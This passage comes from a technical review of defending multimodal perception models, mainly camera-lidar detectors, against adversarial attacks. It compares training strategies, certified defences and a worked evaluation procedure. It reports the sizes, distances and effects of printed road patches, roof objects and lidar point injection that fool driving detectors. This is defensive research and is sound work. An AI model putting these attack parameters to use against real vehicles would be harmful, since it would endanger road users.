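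They also report defence results only for the object optimised for both sensors. The denoising layers protect only the image network, so an obvious next test would be a new object optimised for the lidar. Without that test, it is unclear from the low overall success rate whether the lidar has become the easier sensor to attack.

### Going outside the trained budget or region

An attacker may not need to switch streams or goals. Wang and colleagues' detectors, which were adversarially trained on lidar, did worse than undefended ones when the attack moved only the lidar points around cars.

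Patches on the road surface could open the same kind of gap in camera-lidar detectors. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the ground seven metres ahead of the car lowered the mAP of two versions of BEVFusion by 57% and 38%, although it covered none of the objects they were meant to detect. The mAP of the other four fused detectors changed by less than 1.5%.

The paper attributes the difference to the network that processes the image. Both BEVFusion versions use a transformer, which can connect distant parts of a picture, whereas most of the other models use a convolutional network, which works more locally. When the researchers retrained one BEVFusion version with a convolutional network, a map of the areas sensitive to attack showed them more concentrated on the objects. The researchers did not report how well the road patch worked against the retrained model.

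Training the original BEVFusion only on attacks inside object boxes would therefore leave out a region where attacks are known to work. *Fusion is Not Enough* tested undefended detectors, so it is only an inference that the road patch would defeat the hardened model. Training inside the boxes might also help against patches elsewhere, since some of Wang and colleagues' box-trained detectors resisted attacks on the whole input.

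The patch also worked when printed. The researchers laid it on a closed road, photographed three people standing nearby, and combined the photographs with unaltered lidar data from nuScenes. The detector's average confidence score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

Distance and size limit what such an attacker can do. A larger road patch lowered mAP by 59% at nine metres but by less than 1% at ten. A half-metre patch on a vehicle cut the detector's confidence by 79% at five metres and by 4% at fifteen, while a one-metre patch still cut it by 78% at fifteen. Training on half-metre patches would thus leave the detector open to an attacker who used a larger sheet of paper. Tu and colleagues also found that larger roof objects were more effective, and they warn that adversarial training may not generalise to attacks outside its threat model.

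## How to choose the attacks used in training

To protect a fused model, a developer can train against attacks on one stream, on each stream in turn, on whichever stream's attack does the most damage at each step, or on all streams at once. The developer can also update only the fusion layers, or put more effort into the streams that are easiest to attack.

### What each option minimises and costs

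Let $R_i$ be the model's average loss under the worst allowed change to stream $i$ alone, and $R_{\text{joint}}$ its average loss when the attacker may change all $n$ streams together. For any given model,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i \;\le\; R_{\text{joint}}.$$

As explained earlier, a low joint loss would therefore cover every single-stream attack, but training may not get it that low.

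Each step of a PGD attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. A backward pass gives the gradients for all the streams, so a ten-step joint attack costs about as much as a ten-step attack on one stream. Finding the worst single stream takes a separate attack on each. (Text is an exception, because the attacker has to search over words.)

| Attacks used in training | Quantity minimised | Attack passes per update, for two streams and ten steps |
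|---|---|---|
| Stream A only | $R_A$ | 10 |
| Streams in alternation | Average of the $R_i$ | 10 |
| Worst single stream | Largest $R_i$ | 20 |
| All streams at once | $R_{\text{joint}}$ | 10 |
| Each stream in turn, updating only the fusion layers | Clean loss plus the sum of the $R_i$ | 20 |
| All streams, with a penalty on vulnerability | $R_{\text{joint}}$ plus the penalty | 10, plus the penalty's own gradients |

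### One stream only

The camera-lidar and CLIP experiments tested this option directly and mostly found harm or no benefit for the other stream. An indirect result from Zhang and colleagues looks better. In one experiment on the sentiment dataset CMU-MOSEI, they trained only against attacks on video, the stream where attacks had most damaged the undefended model, and then attacked the trained model with PGD.

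The experiment used four versions of one-step adversarial training. When training did not cover every stream, the model classified 51.9%, 60.0%, 62.8% and 65.0% of examples correctly both before and after the attack. When training covered all three streams, the figures were 55.8%, 63.8%, 63.8% and 61.7%. The undefended model scored zero. Covering all three streams was better in three of the four cases, but by at most 4 points.

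Protection may have spread from video to the other streams, or most of the attack's damage may have come through video. Attacking the text and the sound separately would distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report that test for the video-trained model.

### Taking turns or picking the worst stream

Kim and Ghosh designed an algorithm called TrainSSN, for "single source noise", that trains on whichever corrupted source currently does the most harm. With $n$ sources it works as follows:

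1. Take a batch of clean examples and make $n$ copies, adding noise to a different source in each copy.
2. Run the model on every copy and compare the $n$ losses.
3. Run the copy with the largest loss through the model again, compute the gradients and update the weights.
4. Make the next update on an unaltered batch, to preserve clean accuracy, then return to the first step.

A noisy update takes $n+1$ forward passes and one backward pass. The developer could instead compute gradients for every copy and keep those from the copies with the largest loss, but this takes $n$ backward passes and memory that grows with $n$.

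A faster version, TrainSSNAlt, skips the comparison and corrupts each source in turn. As a baseline, Kim and Ghosh also trained with noise on all sources at once. They tested all three methods on car detection in KITTI, using AVOD with three ways of combining camera and lidar features. Mean fusion averages the two sets of features, concatenation joins them end to end, and Kim and Ghosh's "latent ensemble layer" learns which channels to mix.

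The table gives minAP, the lower of the two scores with noise on one sensor, for 3D detection of the easiest cars.

| Fusion layer and weights trained | Undefended | Sources in turn | Worst source | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, whole network | 47.41 | 71.66 | 71.65 | 61.53 |
| Ensemble layer, whole network | 61.97 | 68.63 | 68.16 | 74.24 |
| Mean, fusion and later layers | 47.41 | 70.09 | 62.46 | 52.72 |
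| Ensemble layer, fusion and later layers | 61.97 | 62.76 | 67.98 | 68.08 |
| Concatenation, fusion and later layers | 31.23 | 44.25 | 64.39 | 68.21 |

Every method raised the weakest score, but the best method depended on the fusion layer. When the whole network was trained with mean fusion, the worst-source method beat noise on all sources by 10 points. It also balanced the sensors better, with a gap between the two scores (maxDiffAP) of 3.71 rather than 14.48. With the ensemble layer, noise on all sources was 6 points better on the easiest cars, but the worst-source method stayed slightly ahead on cars of moderate difficulty, at 60.39 to 58.25.

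In the first row, taking turns between sources worked as well as picking the worst source, but in the last row it was 20 points worse. Kim and Ghosh suggest that taking turns can be enough when there are only two sources and the whole network can adapt its features.

The paper describes performance on clean data as preserved. That is true for the easiest cars with mean fusion, where the worst-source method lowered the score by 0.1 points, but on moderate cars the clean 3D score fell from 72.74 to 67.10.

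These experiments used Gaussian noise rather than attacks. The image noise had a standard deviation of about 191 on a 0–255 scale, which resembles a failing camera more than a subtle perturbation. An appendix defines a version of the loss that uses the worst-case change to each source, but the researchers did not train a detector with it. Training with Kim and Ghosh's loss did little to stop the image attacks that Park and colleagues ran on AVOD. The noise results can therefore help compare ways of organising the training, but they can't predict how much protection it will give.

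With many streams or many kinds of attack, trying every attack before each update takes a lot of computation. Guo and colleagues avoided this when training robot policies by treating the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which an algorithm learns from past results which option gives the highest reward. Each update then needs only one disturbance. They tested this method only on noise and clutter, so its benefit against adversarial attacks is unknown.

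### All streams at once

Some later papers cite Kim and Ghosh in support of joint training. Wang, Wu and colleagues, for example, do so in proposing and testing joint attacks on camera and lidar. But Kim and Ghosh's own method, TrainSSN, corrupts one source at a time and was meant to outperform training with noise on all sources. The support for joint training comes from Kim and Ghosh's result for linear classifiers, discussed earlier, which does not guarantee that the streams end up balanced.

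Even when both sensors were noisy, joint training gave the lowest score of the three methods with mean fusion. Kim and Ghosh's detector scored 61.26 after training with noise on both sensors, 69.33 after worst-source training and 71.63 after taking turns. They attribute this to the corrupted features and the limits of averaging. With the ensemble layer, joint training scored highest.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* presents multi-channel adversarial training as the way to counter the harm that Wang, Wu and colleagues found after training on one sensor. As described earlier, joint training helped some of their detectors but not all. Joint training is a sensible first attempt because it takes about the same resources as training on one stream, but the developer still has to test each stream separately.

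### Training only the fusion layers

Yang, Lin and colleagues leave the encoders as they are and train the part of the model that combines their features. They assume that when an attacker alters one stream out of three or more, the other streams still agree with each other.

Their model has $k$ frozen encoders, which produce features $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and an "odd-one-out" network $o$ that estimates which stream, if any, is inconsistent. The fusion layer contains $k+1$ small networks. Network $e_i$ combines every stream except $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ combines them all. The layer then weights their outputs by the estimated probabilities:

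$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i(z)\, e_i(z_{-i}) + o_{k+1}(z)\, e_{k+1}(z).$$

If $o$ is confident that someone has altered the camera image, nearly all the weight goes to the network that ignores the camera.

For each training update, the researchers take a clean batch and attack it through each stream in turn, computing every attack against the complete current model, including the odd-one-out network. This gives one clean version of the batch and $k$ attacked ones. They add up two losses over all of these versions, one for the task and one for identifying the altered stream, and update only the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers. Freezing the encoders reduces the number of weights to update but not the computation needed for the attacks, since the gradients still have to pass back through the encoders to reach the pixels.

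The table shows average precision for cars in KITTI and accuracy in percent for the other two tasks. The last column gives the score of an ordinary model that never receives the attacked stream, which serves as a ceiling.

| Task and attacked stream | Undefended | Defended | Model without that stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: colour image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars: lidar depth map | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
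| Cars: stereo depth map | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Kitchen actions: video frames | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Kitchen actions: motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Kitchen actions: sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Positive or negative opinion: sound | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Positive or negative opinion: video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Positive or negative opinion: text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Clean performance changed little. Accuracy on kitchen actions rose from 30.2% to 31.4%. In a supplementary comparison with equal training time, the clean score for cars fell from 92.8 to 91.3 with the defence, which is within the variation between parts of the validation data.

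Most of the protection comes from finding the altered stream. When Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network, which identifies that stream, with random guesses, accuracy on kitchen actions under attack fell back to zero, and the score for cars under image attack dropped to 17.9.

The trained network identified the attacked stream 93 to 98% of the time on KITTI but 73 to 89% on the kitchen videos. The KITTI streams are highly redundant. Detectors with only one of the three inputs scored between 87.0 and 92.9 on cars, compared with 93.5 for the detector with all three. In the kitchen videos, each stream adds more information that the others lack, so the streams are harder to check against each other and leaving one out reduces performance more.

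The experiments tested this approach only against digital attacks on one of three streams at a time. An attacker who alters two streams consistently could make the clean stream look like the odd one out. The design also needs separate encoders, which rules out early fusion. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues found early-fusion models notably less robust than late-fusion ones.

### Putting more effort into vulnerable streams

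Zhang and colleagues' method, VARMAT, measures how vulnerable each stream is during training. It estimates the vulnerability of stream $m$ as

$$v_m = \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|_F \, \|x_m\|_F,$$

the gradient norm times the feature norm, as in the approximation of the loss increase given earlier.

The researchers first used this estimate to build a stronger attack. They divide each $v_m$ by the total to get the stream's share, then adjust how concentrated the shares are with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

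$$w_m = \frac{\exp(s_m / T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j / T)}, \qquad s_m = \frac{v_m}{\sum_j v_j}.$$

The attack multiplies each stream's budget by $w_m$. Suppose two streams have vulnerabilities of 6 and 2, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. At $T = 0.5$ the first stream gets a weight of 0.73, and at $T = 0.1$ it gets 0.99.

An attack that puts more of its budget on the more vulnerable streams can expose weaknesses that an even split misses. One adversarially trained sentiment model had 61.7% accuracy under ordinary PGD but 53.6% under this kind of attack. For another model, the difference was only 0.6 points.

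Training on this stronger attack worked worse than ordinary adversarial training in all four versions, with accuracy under ordinary PGD between 17.5% and 52.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training methods that reuse perturbations from earlier epochs, which conflict with a budget that keeps changing. That doesn't seem to explain the result for FGSM-RS, which they list as not reusing perturbations. Its accuracy still fell from 55.8% to 35.5%.

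VARMAT therefore keeps an even split between the streams in its training attacks and adds the penalty on gradient norms described earlier,

$$\beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|_F,$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength. Streams with larger gradients contribute more to the penalty, so training puts more pressure on them. Penalising only the most vulnerable stream in each epoch gave results 2 to 6 points lower than penalising all of them.

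The headline gains of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 percentage points are the largest on each of three datasets across four training methods and several attacks. The table shows the results underlying them and the range of gains across the four methods under ordinary PGD at the same strength.

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack behind the headline gain | Gains under ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) | 55.76 to 68.49 | 3.7 to 12.7 |
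| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 35.82 to 58.03 | 7.8 to 18.3 |
| AVMNIST (digits from images and sound) | 1.55 to 12.74 | 1.3 to 10.7 |

The AVMNIST model remained weak even after its largest gain in robustness, and its clean accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.2%. In tests on CMU-MOSEI that attacked one stream at a time, the penalty helped the vulnerable streams most and roughly maintained robustness on the others, which suggests that it did not just move the weakness from one stream to another.

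When Zhang and colleagues applied similar attacks to the inputs instead of the features, accuracy fell to 9.6% for the FGSM-RS version of VARMAT, which had produced the main reported gain on CMU-MOSEI. The other versions' accuracy fell to between 39% and 54%. The test was harsh, since some of the input changes may have exceeded what a real sensor could record, but developers should not take robustness to feature attacks as evidence of robustness to input attacks.

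### Guarantees for each stream

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against a stronger attack. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents one for models with several inputs. Its guarantee covers attacks that alter up to $r_i$ elements of each stream $i$, such as pixels or audio frames, in all streams at once.

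The defence repeatedly draws a random sample of $k_i$ of the $n_i$ elements in each stream, runs the model on the sample and takes a vote. An attacker who has altered only a few elements will be absent from many of the samples. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. If the attacker modifies elements without adding or deleting any, the output cannot change as long as, apart from small rounding terms,

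$$p_A - p_B \ge 2\left(1 - \prod_i \frac{\binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i}}{\binom{n_i}{k_i}}\right).$$

Each fraction is the probability that a sample from stream $i$ contains no altered elements.

For example, a defence might sample 100 pixels from an image and 50 from a depth map, each of which has 10,000 pixels. If the attacker changes 20 pixels in each, the probability that the sample contains no changed pixels is about 0.82 for the image and 0.90 for the depth map, and the winning class needs a lead of about 0.52 for the prediction to be guaranteed. If the attacker changes only the image, a lead of about 0.36 is enough. The formula therefore gives a separate guarantee for each stream, so a developer can check whether a change in training has weakened any of them.

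The guarantee covers attacks that change a limited number of elements, by any amount. It doesn't cover the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack, which changes every pixel slightly. Wang, Fu and colleagues tested the method on road segmentation and emotion recognition, where it gave better guarantees than an extension of a leading single-stream defence.

For camera-lidar models, *COMMIT* (2024) certifies performance under physical transformations such as rotation. It reports a 53.23% improvement in certified robustness to rotation for fused models over single-sensor ones. Stickers and injected lidar points are different threats and need their own tests.

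### A decision procedure, worked for two sensors

Consider a shuttle bus whose detector combines a front camera with a lidar. All the limits and scores in this example are invented.

The choice of attacks depends on what an attacker can reach. Anyone can print a patch and put it on a vehicle or on the road. Someone with a laser rig can add false lidar points without changing the image. A shaped and painted object on a car roof changes both the image and the lidar points. Nobody outside the company can edit the data inside the bus. The developer therefore needs three attacks: camera only, lidar only and both.

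**The developer sets each attack's budget and region from physical limits.** The camera attack may use printable colours in a patch up to one metre square, including on the road, where it covers none of the objects to detect. The lidar attack may add up to 200 points where a laser could reach. The roof object may be up to half a metre in each direction, and its shape and colours must determine the changes to both sensors' data. The developer tests each attack with two aims, hiding a vehicle and creating a phantom, and scores the more damaging one.

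The developer also writes down the success criteria before training, so that the results can't influence them. Clean mAP must be at least 62, each single-sensor score at least 45 and the score with both sensors attacked at least 30. No score under attack may fall more than 2 points below a control model's, since repeated training runs vary by about that much.

The developer measures the undefended model under attacks on each sensor, because the weaker sensor can differ between detectors, as the *AdvMTO* results showed. A result for another detector is therefore a poor substitute. The shuttle's detector scores 22 under camera attacks and 41 under lidar attacks. The developer also trains a control model on clean data for the same extra time.

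The camera is the weaker sensor, so the developer tries camera-only training first. But the attacker can also reach the lidar, so the developer trains a second model against whichever single-sensor attack does the most damage. With two sensors, finding that attack takes only twice as many attack passes as camera-only training. The odd-one-out method isn't suitable because there is no third sensor to show which one is wrong when the camera and lidar conflict.

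**Retest every stream.** The developer computes new attacks for each model, with more steps than in training.

| Model | Clean | Camera attack | Lidar attack | Both | Meets the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 65 | 22 | 41 | 12 | No |
| Control, extra clean training | 66 | 23 | 41 | 12 | No |
| Camera attacks only | 63 | 48 | 33 | 20 | No: lidar score fell by 8 |
| Worst single sensor | 63 | 46 | 47 | 24 | No: too weak when both are attacked |
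| Worst single sensor, with roof objects in a third of batches | 62 | 45 | 46 | 32 | Yes |

Camera-only training more than doubled the score under camera attacks but lowered it under lidar attacks, which a developer who tested only camera attacks would have missed. Lower clean accuracy does not fully explain the drop, because the camera-trained model kept 52% of its clean score under lidar attacks, compared with 62% for the control model.

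**Stop or revise.** When a model fails, the pattern of scores suggests what to change:

| Result | Likely cause | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| The trained stream did not improve | The training attack was too weak, or so strong that training failed | More attack steps, or a smaller budget or region |
| Another stream got worse while clean accuracy held | The model relies more on that stream | Include attacks on it |
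| Every score fell, including clean accuracy | Training was too harsh | A smaller budget or more clean batches |
| Each stream passes alone, but not together | Training contained no joint attacks | Add joint attacks to some batches |
| Fewer missed objects, but phantoms remain | The training attack aimed mainly to hide objects, or the sensors are misaligned | Train against phantoms and check the alignment |

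In the example, the developer added roof objects in response to the fourth row, and the next model met every criterion. Repeated revision can also overfit a model to its tests, so the developer should reserve one attack algorithm and a set of scenes for a final test. If two revisions in a row bring no gain larger than the variation between training runs, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help. Adding a sensor or changing the fusion layer may be a better use of time. Otherwise, the developer can claim protection against fewer attacks.

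### When training on one stream is reasonable

Training on one stream is reasonable if an attacker can reach only that stream. For example, a speech recogniser might combine public microphone sound with text from the operator's own locked database. The other streams must actually be out of the attacker's reach, and someone should check this access limit whenever the system changes.

Adversarial training on one stream can also make sense when attacks on the other streams require so many more resources that they remain unattractive even after the model becomes more vulnerable to them. It can be a good first step when one stream has almost no protection, as with images in CLIP.

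A developer who can replace one encoder without changing the rest of the model takes a smaller risk, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues found with CLIP. In all these cases, testing the streams left out of training takes far less work than training on them, and anyone who claims robustness should name the stream used in training and report scores under attacks on the others.
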